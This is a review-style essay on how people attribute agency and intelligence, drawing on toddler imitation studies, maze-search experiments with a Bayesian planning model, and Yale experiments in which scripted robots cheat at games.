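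The children then had 20 seconds with each toy. Those who had watched the failures completed the act in 80 per cent of trials, compared with 76 per cent for those who had watched the successes and 24 per cent for those who had seen no demonstration. In a further control group, the adult handled the toys for the same length of time without performing or attempting the acts, and these children completed the act in 20 per cent of trials.

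Meltzoff's experiment covers three of the four combinations in the crossed design. Among toddlers who saw an attempt, those who saw it succeed completed the act 4 percentage points less often than those who saw it fail. Among toddlers who saw no success, those who saw an attempt completed the act 60 points more often than those who didn't. These are completion rates, not ratings of agency, but the contrast is large. The toddlers who saw the adult fail still treated his movements as aimed at something, even though they were about to outperform him.

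The two demonstration groups had similar means, 4.0 and 3.8 acts out of five, but each group had only ten children. Given the spread of the scores, seeing the act succeed could still have a true advantage of nearly one act. The effect of seeing the attempt is far too large to be explained by small samples.

Perhaps the children only noticed which parts went together, since a failed attempt brings the beads close to the cylinder and the stick close to the button. This is most plausible for the beads, which the adult in the control group set down well away from the cylinder. It is less plausible for the box, because the adult in the control group moved the stick directly over the button, and only one child in ten then pressed it, compared with nine in ten after the failed attempts. The children also did not stumble on the acts while copying the adult's slips. Those who saw the failed attempts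 completed the act an average of about five seconds after touching a toy, hardly longer than those who had seen it succeed. Children did copy pointless movements when they had seen nothing else, as nine of the ten in the handling group did at least once.

The missing combination is success without a goal, as when an adult knocks the beads into the cylinder by accident. Carpenter, Akhtar and Tomasello (1998) came close to testing this. An adult performed actions that all produced an interesting result, but marked some as deliberate by saying "There!" and others as accidental by saying "Woops!". Infants aged 14 to 18 months copied almost twice as many of the deliberate ones. The words helped the infants, but both kinds of action produced results they could copy.

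Meltzoff also tested whether children would infer the goal from the movements alone. He built a device with two mechanical arms whose pincers gripped the dumbbell, pulled outwards and slipped off the end, much as the adult's fingers had. Of the 30 children who watched a person fail in this way, 60 per cent pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10 per cent of the 30 who watched the device. Both groups watched closely, and neither seemed frightened.

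The person and the device performed equally badly, so the difference is another problem for the performance account, but it doesn't clearly support the intention account either. Toddlers already know a lot about people, and the device's movements never showed persistence as circumstances changed. More importantly, no group saw the device succeed. If toddlers rarely copy machines at all, they might have left the dumbbell alone even after watching the pincers pull it apart. In that case, the result would reflect their reluctance to learn from machines and wouldn't show whether they saw a goal.

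Meltzoff thought his results showed at least that the children saw human acts as having goals. He left open whether they also imagined an intention in the adult's mind that caused the act.

### No toy either way

In *Unwilling versus unable*, Behne, Carpenter and colleagues (2005) compared how infants reacted when an adult wouldn't hand over a toy and when she couldn't. The unwilling adult teased the child with the toy or played with it herself. The unable adult might drop it by accident. Infants aged 9, 12 and 18 months showed more impatience with the unwilling adult, for example by reaching or looking away. Six-month-olds showed no sign of telling the two apart.

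The design cleverly holds the outcome constant. Infants pay particular attention to bad outcomes, but they didn't get the toy from either adult, so its loss can't explain why they reacted differently. Their reactions still have more than one possible explanation. An adult who is waving a toy about still has it, so reaching for it may be worth a try even for an infant who has no idea why the adult is keeping it. Being teased is also a different experience from watching somebody fumble, whatever the intentions behind it. Varying how the adult was unwilling or unable helps, because no single gesture then separates the two cases.

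Chimpanzees can also make this distinction, without any training. In *'Unwilling' versus 'unable'*, Call, Hare and colleagues found that the chimpanzees produced more behaviours and left the testing station earlier when a person was unwilling to give them food than when the person was unable to.

In both studies the observers reacted to a person, whom they may already have regarded as an agent. They distinguished between two kinds of behaviour, which is easier than deciding whether a strange object is an agent.

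### Learning from success

Infants can work out the goal of a successful reach from its result, a hand on a ball, but when a reach fails they have to use the movement. Brandone and Wellman (2009), in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, tested when infants become able to work out the goal of a failed reach. Infants watched a person reach over a barrier for a ball. Some saw the person get it, and others saw the reach fall short. The experimenters then took the barrier away and compared how long the infants looked at a direct reach and at the same arching reach as before, much as Gergely and colleagues had done with the circle.

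Ten- and 12-month-olds seemed to expect a direct reach whether or not the earlier reaches had succeeded, while eight-month-olds seemed to expect it only after successful ones. Taken at face value, this means that infants understand goals in successful acts about two months before they understand them in failed ones. But infants who look equally long at two events may understand the difference and find both equally interesting. Failed reaches may also just be harder to follow.

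If the delay is real, success has a role that is compatible with the intention account. Infants may first learn what reaching is for by seeing many reaches end in a grasp, and then use that knowledge to recognise a reach that falls short. They would learn from successful actions which goals go with which movements, but would not need to see success every time to recognise a goal.

Adults could be in a similar position with a machine whose movements they have never seen. If its first few attempts fail, they may not realise that these were attempts. People who had already seen it succeed once might see the same failures as persistence. The order in which an experimenter shows successes and failures could therefore affect how much agency people see, even if everyone watches the same set.

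## The mouse in the maze: good plans and lucky finds

In *Outcome or Strategy?*, Kryven, Ullman and colleagues (2016) showed adults short films of a mouse looking for food in a maze and asked how intelligent each mouse was. The task separates the quality of a plan from its result, because a sensible search can take a long time and a careless one can find the food almost at once. The experiments measure attributed intelligence, which is related to agency attribution but distinct from it.

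A moth that keeps flying into a lamp seems to want something but doesn't seem clever. In *Attributed Intelligence*, Kryven (2018) retells Valentino Braitenberg's thought experiment about vehicles with little more than two light sensors and two motors. If each sensor drives the motor on the opposite side, the vehicle steers towards a light and appears to like it. An observer could see a goal in the vehicle's behaviour and still rate its intelligence close to zero.

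The instructions in the maze experiments told participants that each mouse wanted to reach the food as quickly as possible. The ratings therefore can't show whether evidence of a goal makes people see an agent, but they can show whether people who already know the goal consider how the mouse pursues it, not just the result. The intention account depends on people being able to do this, because an observer who judged only by results would give no credit for a sensible attempt that failed.

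### What the mouse believes and how it chooses

A computer program produced the mouse's movements. The mouse knows where the walls are but not where the food is, and it can see only what the walls don't block. Viewers see the maze from above, and squares the mouse hasn't yet seen appear dark.

The program stores a probability for every open square, which represents the mouse's belief that the food is there. When the mouse sees that a square is empty, its probability drops to zero, and the program rescales the rest so that they add up to one:

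new probability of an unseen square = old probability ÷ total old probability of all unseen squares

This is Bayes' rule for a mouse that never misperceives. Kryven's thesis works through an example with 20 open squares, each with a starting probability of 0.05. The mouse enters at the top left corner, where it can see along the top corridor and down the left one. It sees ten empty squares, so the probability for each of the ten unseen squares rises to 0.1. Five unseen squares form a cross-shaped room in the middle of the maze, and the other five form a long room at the bottom. The mouse can go east, which leads to the middle room first, or south, which leads to the bottom room first.

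The rooms are equally likely to contain the food, but the middle one is closer. To compare the two directions, the program gives less weight to squares that take longer to reach, multiplying the weight by 0.7 for each extra move:

value of a direction = sum over unseen squares of (probability × 0.7ⁿ⁻¹)

Here n is the smallest number of moves that would bring the mouse to the square if it set off in that direction.

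| First move | Moves needed to reach each of the ten unseen squares | Average | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | 4, 5, 6, 6, 6, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9 | 6.8 | 0.148 |
| South | 5, 6, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 10 | 8.2 | 0.093 |

East is the better choice. (The calculation is a simplification, since it uses the shortest distance to each square and not the length of one route through them all.)

An optimal mouse always takes the direction with the higher value. Other mice follow a softmax rule, which turns values into probabilities:

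probability of direction i = exp(Qᵢ/τ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(Qⱼ/τ)

Q is the value of a direction and τ is the noise parameter. The mouse in the example goes east 99.6 per cent of the time with τ at 0.01 and 63 per cent of the time with τ at 0.1. With τ at 1, its choice is close to a coin toss. Kryven and colleagues set τ at 0.01 for their noisy mice, which therefore make mistakes mainly when the directions are close in value. If two directions differed in value by only 0.01, such a mouse would pick the worse one about 27 per cent of the time.

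Mice can depart from the best plan in two other ways. A forgetful mouse gradually loses track of which squares it has checked and has to go back to them. A mouse with prior knowledge starts with a strong, correct belief about where the food is. Viewers have heard that the food could be in any dark square, so to them the mouse seems to make a lucky guess.

### Reading a plan from a path

Inverse planning runs this model backwards. The observer sees a path and works out which settings of the model would most probably have produced it:

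P(settings | path) ∝ P(settings) × P(first move | settings) × P(second move | settings) × …

Suppose the mouse in the example goes south. A mouse with even beliefs and a noise of 0.01 would do that only 0.4 per cent of the time. A mouse with a hunch might start with a probability of 0.81 on the nearest square of the bottom room and 0.01 on every other square. After it looks down both corridors, the same arithmetic gives south a value of about 0.22 and east about 0.07, so it would almost certainly go south. If the observer thought both kinds of mouse equally common beforehand, this one move would favour the hunch by about 250 to 1. If the alternative were a much noisier mouse, with τ at 0.1, the odds would be less than 3 to 1, and the observer would have to keep watching.

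The experiments use the model as a benchmark to test whether people's ratings follow it, without assuming that viewers do these calculations in their heads. Formal scores of goal-directedness also compare a system's behavior with what it would do if it were pursuing a goal.

The example also shows how a plan differs from its outcome. By the distances in the table, going south is the shorter way to the food for two of its ten possible places, going east is shorter for five, and they tie for three. A mouse that goes south has made the worse choice even when the food is in one of those two places. Kryven's thesis treats the outcome as varying by chance from one search to the next, and efficiency as its expected value. Viewers who rate efficiency should ignore where the food happened to be.

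### Twelve people in a laboratory

In the first experiment, 12 people from the University of Waterloo each watched 30 films and rated the mouse from 1 (less intelligent) to 5 (more intelligent). They gave optimal mice an average of 4.7 when the mice were lucky and 4.6 when they were unlucky. In half of the mazes, an optimal mouse had to search everywhere before it found the food, but this barely lowered its rating.

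Mice with prior knowledge got a rating of only 3.9, although they could find the food in fewer moves. These viewers noticed when a mouse had reached the food by a route that wasn't justified by what it had seen. Lucky guesses lowered the rating even though viewers couldn't predict their success, whereas Yudkowsky has remarked that he has to see an intelligence behind a success he couldn't have predicted. But he had skilled mathematicians in mind, and these viewers could easily see that the mouse had no good reason for its choice.

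Mice that moved at random received the lowest rating, 1.6. According to the thesis, they reached the food in fewer than 20 steps, about as many as the other mice needed on average, so speed can't explain the low rating. Participants saw only two films of these mice, but the gap of roughly three points between them and the optimal mice is very large on a five-point scale.

The reason for a mistake mattered too. Mice that only slipped now and then scored 4.1, those that slipped and forgot scored 3.0, and those that also had a hunch scored 2.1. The thesis suggests that viewers may have been too hard on forgetful mice. Squares a mouse had already seen stayed visible on the screen, so viewers probably assumed the mouse could still see them too.

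Kryven and colleagues found that their ranking of the mice by quality of planning explained 53.7 per cent of the variation in viewers' ratings. Two simpler cues that viewers might have used, the number of moves and any retracing of steps, together explained 31.5 per cent. The number of moves was a poor guide by itself, since a long search can be thorough. Searches that averaged 14 moves scored 4.0 and those that averaged 23 scored 3.1, but the longest, which averaged 31, scored 3.7.

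All the mice eventually found the food, so a bad outcome in this experiment only meant a slow search. We therefore can't conclude that viewers would have been as generous to a mouse that planned well but never found any. The sample was also only 12 people from one university, who may not represent anyone else. Given the standard errors of 0.11, good luck could still raise an optimal mouse's rating by about 0.4 points.

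### Thirty people online

The second experiment showed that it would have been risky to generalise. Kryven and colleagues recruited 32 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and analysed the ratings of 30. The participants watched 40 films. About half ended as soon as the mouse had chosen a room, before anyone could know whether it was the right one.

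This time lucky optimal mice scored 4.5 and unlucky ones 4.1. Kryven and colleagues reported the difference as statistically significant. In her thesis, Kryven analysed the average rating of each film instead, and the difference was no longer significant. The comparison used three films of lucky optimal mice and four of unlucky ones, so a peculiarity of one or two mazes could have produced much of the difference.

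The participants also disagreed in a way the averages didn't show. Kryven and colleagues checked how closely each person's ratings followed the number of moves, the number of revisits and the quality of the plan. The participants fell into two clusters, with 19 people judging by strategy and 11 by outcome.

| Film | Average rating, strategy cluster | Average rating, outcome cluster |
|---|---|---|
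| Optimal and lucky | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| Optimal and unlucky | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Lucky guess | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| Occasional slips | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Occasional slips and lucky guess | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Stopped after a good choice | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Stopped after a poor choice | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Random-looking search | 1.1 | 1.3 |

The outcome cluster rated lucky optimal mice 1.54 points above unlucky ones. The strategy cluster rated them about equally.

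The first four rows of the table resemble the crossed design, with a good plan in place of goal pursuit and good luck in place of success. If we treat the mice with occasional slips as poor planners without luck, we can calculate both effects as before.

| Group | Effect of good luck | Effect of a good plan |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory participants (12) | −0.05 | 0.65 |
| Online, strategy cluster (19) | −0.1 | 0.4 |
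| Online, outcome cluster (11) | 1.6 | 0 |
| Online, everyone (30) | 0.45 | 0.25 |

The last row suggests that people care about both luck and planning, and about luck rather more. That describes neither cluster. Most people ignored luck, while a minority seemed to care about nothing else. (The effects of a good plan are probably too small here, since mice with occasional slips still planned well most of the time.)

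These figures are somewhat circular. People whose ratings follow the number of moves will naturally prefer mice that find the food quickly, so sorting people by what their ratings follow makes a large gap between the clusters almost inevitable. The participants' own explanations are better evidence that the division is real. At the end, Kryven and colleagues asked them how they had made their decisions. One said it depended on whether the mouse "checked every nook and cranny", and another said it depended on how long the mouse took to find the treat. Two raters, working independently, agreed on how to classify 27 of the 30 answers, 19 as strategy and 8 as outcome. All 8 outcome answers came from people in the outcome cluster.

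The films that stopped early also support the division. People in the strategy cluster rated a good choice of room 0.32 points above a poor one without seeing the result. People in the outcome cluster rated the two choices alike and stayed near the middle of the scale, as if they were waiting for the result.

Even the outcome cluster rated random-looking mice at only 1.3, two points below slow but optimal ones. The random films were of ordinary length, so people in this cluster can't have judged by the number of moves alone. They may have disliked mice returning to places they had already checked, since their ratings followed revisits even more closely than moves. Mice that looked aimless got low ratings even when they succeeded quickly.

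### Who relies on the outcome?

Kryven and colleagues considered several explanations for the outcome cluster. These viewers may have credited the lucky mice with a hidden skill such as a good sense of smell, which is a reasonable belief about a mouse. If the mouse could smell the food, going straight to it would be a good plan, and the viewers would have been judging strategy after all. They may also have believed in a just world, where those who do well must deserve it. The thesis adds that some may not have understood the mouse's task and simply counted steps.

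Showing the same mouse in a series of mazes would help test the first explanation. A mouse with a good nose would keep finding the food quickly, while one that had just been lucky would soon do badly. Participants in these experiments believed they were watching a different mouse each time, so they had only one search by which to judge each mouse.

People may also rely on outcomes because plans are harder to judge. To know whether a mouse chose well, the viewer has to work out what a good choice would have been, while seeing whether it found the food quickly takes almost no effort. If this explanation is right, people who find planning difficult should rely more on outcomes.

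Kryven's thesis tested that idea by having people solve mazes themselves as well as rate others' searches. *Approximate planning in spatial search* describes a similar task, in which participants steer through a maze and try to reach a hidden exit in as few steps as possible. The thesis measured each person's sensitivity to efficiency as their average rating of optimal searches minus their average rating of suboptimal ones. It measured sensitivity to outcome as their average rating of lucky searches minus their average rating of unlucky ones. Kryven's *Attributed Intelligence* reports that better planners gave more credit for efficiency, and that weaker planners were more likely to judge by outcome.

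*Plans or Outcomes*, published in 2021 by Kryven, Ullman and colleagues, reports three experiments in which people judged a searcher's intelligence. The researchers scored each outcome by how well the searcher did at reaching the goal, and each plan by how close it came to an ideal planner's. Participants used both plans and outcomes to judge intelligence, and they still judged the plan when they couldn't see the outcome. How much weight a person gave to each correlated with their capacity for cognitive reflection, the ability to stop and question the first answer that comes to mind. Psychologists usually measure this with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. Kryven and colleagues concluded that people judge by plans when they have enough context and mental resources, and fall back on outcomes when they don't.

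Other findings fit this conclusion. In research that the 2016 paper cites, adults who had to concentrate on something else found lucky people more likeable, as seven-year-olds do. The thesis describes a study by Pantelis and Feldman, who simulated creatures that evolved while competing for resources. Viewers rated the evolved creatures as more intelligent than unevolved ones. The evolved creatures also got better results, and once the researchers allowed for this, evolution made only a small difference to the ratings. A good plan is probably much harder to work out for a creature among competitors than for a mouse alone in a maze.

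But people also use outcomes when they don't need them, so not every use of outcomes is a sensible shortcut. Baron and Hershey (1988) asked people to evaluate decisions, and made sure they knew they had all the relevant information the decision maker had. The participants still rated the thinking as better, or the decision maker as more competent, when things turned out well. Those who were asked said outcomes shouldn't count, but they counted them anyway. In gambles, they even rated a choice higher when the rejected option would have turned out badly. This may be partly because the outcome draws attention to the arguments on one side.

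People's beliefs about what someone intended can also change how successful the act looks to them, as Preston and colleagues (2011) found. This matters for any experiment that tries to vary success and goal pursuit separately. A near miss by a robot that is clearly trying may look closer to a success than the same miss by a robot that isn't. Part of what the experimenter measured as an effect of trying would then be an effect of apparent success. The experimenter could check for this by asking participants how well the robot did, as well as how much of an agent it seemed.

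### Would losing to the mouse matter?

The thesis and the 2021 experiments show that an observer's own ability affects how she judges others. This doesn't necessarily support the performance account. A weak planner may rely on outcomes because she can't evaluate the plan, whether or not the mouse would beat her.

The performance account instead predicts that weaker planners should rate all mice higher than stronger planners do. A weaker planner would usually need more moves, so the same mouse outperforms her by more or falls behind her by less. But Kryven found that weaker planners gave more weight to outcomes, which raises their ratings of lucky mice relative to unlucky ones. In the 2016 experiment, the outcome cluster rated unlucky optimal mice more than a point lower than the strategy cluster did.

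Participants in the 2016 study didn't solve the mazes themselves, so they had no result to compare with the mouse's. They may have imagined how well they would do, but they could easily have been wrong. Kryven and colleagues thought most adults could easily solve mazes like these. But when Kryven later had people search such mazes, about half of the individual solutions didn't follow the best route. So many viewers who thought they could match an optimal mouse might have planned less well than it did.

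Another weakness of the correlation with ability is that researchers cannot assign people to be good or bad planners. Good planners may also be more patient, or pay closer attention to the instructions. Someone who clicks through 40 films as fast as possible will probably both plan badly and notice little beyond the length of the search.

A test of the performance account has to vary the observer's results while keeping the mouse's fixed, and the maze allows this. Because the food is out of sight, an experimenter can wait until a participant has chosen a room before deciding where the food is, and so can give a good planner a long search and a bad planner a short one. Every participant then watches the same film, in which a mouse finds its food in 12 moves. If participants who had needed 18 moves thought the mouse more intelligent than those who had needed 8 did, the difference would have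 to come from how the participants themselves had fared, because chance would have decided who did better.

To learn whether participants also saw agency in the mouse, the experimenter would have to ask them what it wanted and whether it was acting on its own aims, without telling them beforehand.

### Judging skill from one answer

Some judgements of skill don't seem to depend much on the observer's own ability. In *Inferring Arithmetic Skill from Speed and Accuracy* (2026), Mercier, de Lanerolle and colleagues told people whether someone had solved one arithmetic problem and asked them to predict whether that person would solve others.

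Their model connects skill with success through the difficulty of the problem:

probability of success = Φ((θ − β)/ε)

Here θ is the person's skill, β is the difficulty of the problem, ε is the amount of chance, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If skill equals difficulty, the person succeeds half the time. The observer starts with some idea of how skilled people usually are and revises it with Bayes' rule after seeing a result.

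A simple case shows why difficulty matters. Suppose half of all people are strong (θ = 1), half are weak (θ = −1), and ε is 1. A strong person solves a hard problem (β = 1) half the time, and a weak person solves it about 2 per cent of the time. On an easy problem (β = −1), the strong person succeeds about 98 per cent of the time and the weak person half the time.

| What the observer learns | Probability that the person is strong |
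|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% |
| Solved the hard problem | 96% |
| Failed the hard problem | 34% |
| Solved the easy problem | 66% |
| Failed the easy problem | 4% |

An observer can learn a lot from success at a hard task or failure at an easy one, and much less from success at an easy task or failure at a hard one. Someone who simply gave credit for success would miss this difference.

In the first study, 224 participants each judged five imaginary people. For each person, they learned the result on one problem with a 30-second limit and predicted the results on 14 other problems. Mercier and colleagues found that the averaged predictions accounted for 74 per cent of the variation in the participants' own performance on the same problems. The Bayesian model explained 89 per cent of the variation in the predictions, while two simpler rules explained 39 and 59 per cent. One of those rules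 assumed that anybody who solves a problem has at least the skill it requires.

The weakest 30 per cent at arithmetic made predictions that were almost as accurate on average. Kryven found that judgements depend on the observer's ability, but the two tasks were different. Mercier and colleagues told participants only whether an answer was right, so that they wouldn't have to check it, and people who are bad at sums can still know which sums are hard. Judging a mouse's plan, however, requires some planning. The observer's skill may therefore matter most when she has to evaluate the process herself. Averaging also makes the weaker group look more accurate, because individual mistakes partly cancel out.

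The second study, with 354 participants, tested whether people consider speed when judging skill. Participants learned that someone had solved or failed a problem with a time limit of 20 or 40 seconds. The shorter limit should raise the estimate of skill in both cases, since solving a problem in 20 seconds is harder and failing is more excusable. When participants took the tests themselves, those who had the shorter limit on one problem were somewhat more likely to solve another, whether they had solved or failed the first. But the time limit made no reliable difference to their predictions about other people.

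Participants in the maze experiment's outcome cluster, by contrast, cared a great deal about speed, perhaps partly because they watched the whole search, whereas participants in the arithmetic study only read a time limit. Every completed maze search also succeeded, so viewers who weren't judging the plan had little else to go on. In the arithmetic study, participants could already predict quite well from whether the answer was right and how hard the problem was.

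In both lines of research, observers get very little evidence about each individual. With more evidence, judging by outcomes becomes more like judging by plans, because good and bad luck tend to even out over many searches. In Kryven's worked example, a mouse that always sets off south will sometimes reach the food first, but over a hundred mazes of that kind it should fall well behind one that sets off east. A person who has used the same machine every day for a year can therefore learn a lot about how well it plans from its results alone, even if she could never have worked out the plan herself.

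## The robot that cheats at rock-paper-scissors

Unlike the mouse in the maze, the robot in a series of experiments by researchers at Yale University plays against the people who judge it. The game is rock-paper-scissors, and the robot sometimes cheats. Rock-paper-scissors takes very little skill, so an honest robot and its opponent should each win about a third of the rounds and tie the rest. A robot that changes its hand after the participant has shown theirs can win more often, and the cheating also gives the participant a reason to think that the robot wants to win.

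### Cheating by hand and by word

Short, Hart and colleagues ran the first of these experiments, *No Fair!!*, in 2010. Their robot either played fairly, announced that it had won a round it had lost, or changed its gesture to a winning one, according to *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot* (Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues, 2020). Participants saw more agency in the robot when it cheated than when it played fairly, and the most when it changed its gesture. Short and colleagues concluded that cheating implied a mental state, the desire to win.

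In both kinds of cheat, the robot claims a win it hasn't earned. People can easily explain a false announcement by assuming that the robot misread the hands. Misreading can't easily explain a switch from scissors to paper after the opponent has shown rock, because the robot must have read the opponent's hand correctly to pick the gesture that beats it. The intention account therefore predicts the difference that Short and colleagues found. However, the robot that changed its gesture also moved more, and movement alone can make a thing look alive.

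Short and colleagues counted, among other measures, the words participants said to the robot. This is a rough guide to agency attribution, because people also talk to objects they don't see as agents, such as a jammed printer. The researchers also surveyed participants after the game to check whether the impression of agency lasted. The Yale laboratory's report to its funder, reproduced on the grants website Grantome, describes the impression as long-lasting. People kept treating the cheating robot as a social agent even when they met evidence to the contrary, whereas a moving shape stops seeming alive soon after it comes to rest.

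### Four ways to change a hand

In *Evidence that Robots Trigger a Cheating Detector in Humans*, Litoiu, Ullman and colleagues (2015) had the robot change its hand in every condition and varied what it gained by doing so. With a win counted as 1 point, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1, the four conditions affected the two players' scores as follows.

| The robot's change of hand | Change in the robot's score | Change in the human's score | How the round ends for the human |
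|---|---|---|---|
| From losing to winning | +2 | −2 | Loss |
| From losing to tying | +1 | −1 | Tie |
| From winning to tying | −1 | +1 | Tie |
| From winning to losing | −2 | +2 | Win |

Yasuda and colleagues report that, both during the game and afterwards, participants were more likely to consider the robot an agent when it cheated to win than in any of the other three conditions. According to the laboratory's report on Grantome, participants attributed no agency to a robot that changed a winning hand to a losing one.

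The robot makes a similar extra movement in all four conditions, so movement can't explain why cheating to win stood out. The skill needed to make the change can't explain it either, because a robot has to read its opponent's hand and know the rules just as well to lose on purpose as to win.

The result also counts against the simplest version of the unpredictability account. Few people expect a player to throw away a round it has already won, so changing to a losing hand should be at least as surprising as changing to a winning one. Surprise might still matter in combination with success, as Yudkowsky suggested about mathematicians. Cheating to win is both surprising and successful, unlike an honest win or a thrown round.

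By itself, the intention account doesn't predict the difference either. A father who deliberately loses to his daughter is pursuing a goal, and anyone watching would see it. The robot that switches to a losing hand might be doing the same. To explain why participants didn't see it that way, a supporter of the account has to add that people expect players to want to win. A switch to a winning hand then makes sense, while a switch to a losing hand fits no goal the participant has in mind and looks like a fault. An experimenter could test this by having the robot say "I'll let you have this one" before it throws the round. If participants then saw as much agency in the generous robot as in the cheat, they would be responding to a recognisable goal rather than to cheating itself.

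The performance account correctly predicts that the robot will seem more of an agent when it wins than when it loses. But a couple of dishonest wins hardly change the overall result. Over 30 rounds, an honest robot should win about 10 and lose about 10, and if it turned two of its losses into wins the score would be about 12 to 8. Luck alone often produces a score like that. A good comparison would be between a robot that cheats its way to 12 wins and one that gets 12 honestly. (Fair contests that vary how well the robot plays, such as the one Kshirsagar, Dreyfuss and colleagues (2019) ran for money, are better suited to testing relative performance.)

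The change from losing to tying is the most puzzling of the four. The robot breaks the rules to help itself and deprives the human of a win, yet participants were less likely to see it as an agent than when it cheated to win. Perhaps its motive is less obvious, because a robot that can see the other player's hand and wants to win has no reason to settle for a tie. Or perhaps people react mainly to ending a round with a loss, which happens in only one of the four conditions. People may also be less likely to notice a change that hurts them less.

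### Watching somebody else get cheated

In *Smart Human, Smarter Robot*, Ullman, Leite and colleagues (2014) studied spectators with nothing at stake. They recruited 200 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and analysed the answers of 179. The participants watched videos of Battleship, in which each player hides ships on a grid and the other calls out squares to hit them. One player, Kevin, was a human for 87 participants and a small humanoid robot for the other 92. Everybody watched one video in which Kevin played honestly and another in which he moved a ship to avoid a hit and called the shot a miss. After each video they rated him on scales from 1 to 7.

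| Kevin | Trustworthiness | Intelligence | Intentionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, honest | 5.38 | 4.68 | 5.02 |
| Human, cheating | 1.88 | 4.48 | 5.81 |
| Robot, honest | 5.63 | 4.95 | 4.91 |
| Robot, cheating | 2.36 | 5.22 | 5.29 |

Kevin won the game in every video, so his success can't explain why cheating raised his intentionality rating. If anything, the honest Kevin performed better, since he won without help. The spectators' own losses can't explain it either. But Kevin's opponent lost a hit, so the harm account could still apply if people respond to harm done to others.

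Cheating raised the human's intentionality rating by 0.79 points and the robot's by only 0.38, though the difference between these increases was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). The participants presumably thought the human had a mind in both videos, but they still rated him as more intentional when he cheated. They may have been rating whether he did this particular thing on purpose, not his agency in general. Ullman and colleagues measured intentionality with a single item and suspected that some participants had found it confusing.

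Cheating made the robot seem slightly more intelligent and the human slightly less so. Ullman and colleagues suggest that participants may have compared each player with a typical member of its kind, and that cheating seems clever for a robot but not for a person. They also think the novelty of a cheating robot may have contributed. Participants rated the robot as more intelligent than the human even when the robot played honestly. This may be partly because the researchers told them the robot would remember its shots, whereas the humans in the videos kept track of theirs on paper.

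### Cheating, cursing, insulting and stretching

Yasuda and colleagues returned to rock-paper-scissors to test whether other bad behaviour has the same effect as cheating. They recruited 80 people in and around Yale, 20 for each of four conditions. Each participant played 30 rounds against a NAO, a small humanoid robot that an operator controlled from outside the room. The first ten and last ten rounds were normal, but the robot did something unusual the first two times it lost between rounds 11 and 20.

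Experimenters counted the words each participant spoke in every round, leaving out the chant "rock, paper, scissors, shoot". The table shows the average share of a participant's words spoken in the rounds with the unusual behaviour.

| Condition | What the robot did when it lost | Share of words spoken in those rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | Changed its hand and announced that it had won | 35.5% |
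| Insulting | Conceded, then said that the participant was still bad at the game | 15.1% |
| Cursing | Swore and conceded | 10.1% |
| Control | Said that it needed to stretch its hand, then opened and closed it | 6.5% |

Two rounds are 6.7 per cent of 30, so people in the control condition said about as much in those rounds as in any others. People talked far more in those rounds when the robot cheated. The difference between the cheating robot and the control and cursing robots was statistically significant, but the difference between the cheating and insulting robots fell just short of significance (p = 0.061). People's reactions varied a lot. The gap of about 20 percentage points between cheating and insulting has a standard error of about 10, so the true gap could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 40 points.

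Two coders also judged participants' facial expressions. All three bad behaviours produced more emotion than stretching. People mostly found the cursing and insults funny, while cheating was more likely to leave them angry, confused or surprised, so comparing cheating with the other violations doesn't control for surprise. Yasuda and colleagues also thought the robot might have seemed more robotic because it repeated the same curse or insult the second time.

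After the game, participants described the robot in their own words. Coders who didn't know which condition each person had been in judged whether the answers treated the robot as an agent and whether they gave it beliefs, intentions or desires. Participants who had played the cheating robot did both significantly more often than those in the control condition. The effect outlasted the cheating, since they had played at least ten more honest rounds before describing the robot.

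Yasuda and colleagues describe cheating as the only condition with a lasting effect on perceived agency. But cheating didn't differ significantly from cursing or insulting on this measure, and all three violations led to more attributions of agency than stretching did. Groups of 20 can easily produce such a pattern. If 12 people treated the cheating robot as an agent, 7 the insulting robot and 2 the stretching robot, only the difference between 12 and 2 would be statistically significant. We couldn't say whether the insulting robot belonged with the cheating robot or with the control.

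The coding may also favour cheating because it's hard to describe cheating without implying intention. The coders counted a statement that the robot "rigged the game in his own favor" as an attribution of intention, for example, but someone can report that a robot swore without implying that it wanted anything. Asking participants directly whether the robot had aims of its own would avoid this problem.

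Still, the result is interesting for the intention account because even the control robot talked as if it cared about winning. In ordinary rounds, the robot said "Yes, I win!" after a victory and "Aww, you win!" after a defeat. The cursing robot sounded as if it cared a great deal, but only the cheating robot acted on that apparent wish. If its higher agency score isn't due to chance or the coding, people may give more weight to a robot's actions than to its words.

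### A detector for cheats

Yasuda and colleagues set out three possible explanations for the effect of cheating. Litoiu and colleagues favoured a cheating detector, a mechanism that evolved to protect people from exploitation and makes them quick to see agency in anything that cheats. This would explain why changing to a winning hand had a stronger effect than changing to a losing one. It also fits the stronger verbal reaction to cheating than to cursing.

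The weakness of the hypothesis is that people could produce the same results without a specialised detector, just by assuming that players want to win. The two explanations should predict different responses to a robot that breaks the rules so that a third player wins and the participant loses. A cheating detector might respond even though the robot gained nothing, but an observer who reasons about goals would first need to work out why the robot wanted to help the other player. If participants saw agency just as quickly without knowing the reason, that would favour a detector.

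The hypothesis has trouble explaining the results when the robot cheats to turn its own loss into a tie. A mechanism that protects people from exploitation should respond when a robot takes away a win they have earned. Supporters could reply that the mechanism responds more weakly when the robot takes less, but that would make it harder to distinguish from a general dislike of losing.

### A bias towards bad outcomes

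The negativity bias described by Yasuda and colleagues is close to the harm account. On this view, participants see agency in the cheating robot because it makes them lose, and see none in the robot that throws a round, because it makes them win. The bias also accounts for the change from losing to tying better than the detector does, since a tie is less unpleasant than a loss.

Ordinary losses don't have the same effect, however. The honest robot in the control condition should have beaten each participant about ten times, yet participants attributed less agency to it than to the cheating robot. Supporters of the harm account would have to say that the loss must be unexpected or undeserved. Cheating meets both conditions, so these games can't show which one matters. Morewedge's experiments on losses provide more direct evidence because they don't rely on cheating.

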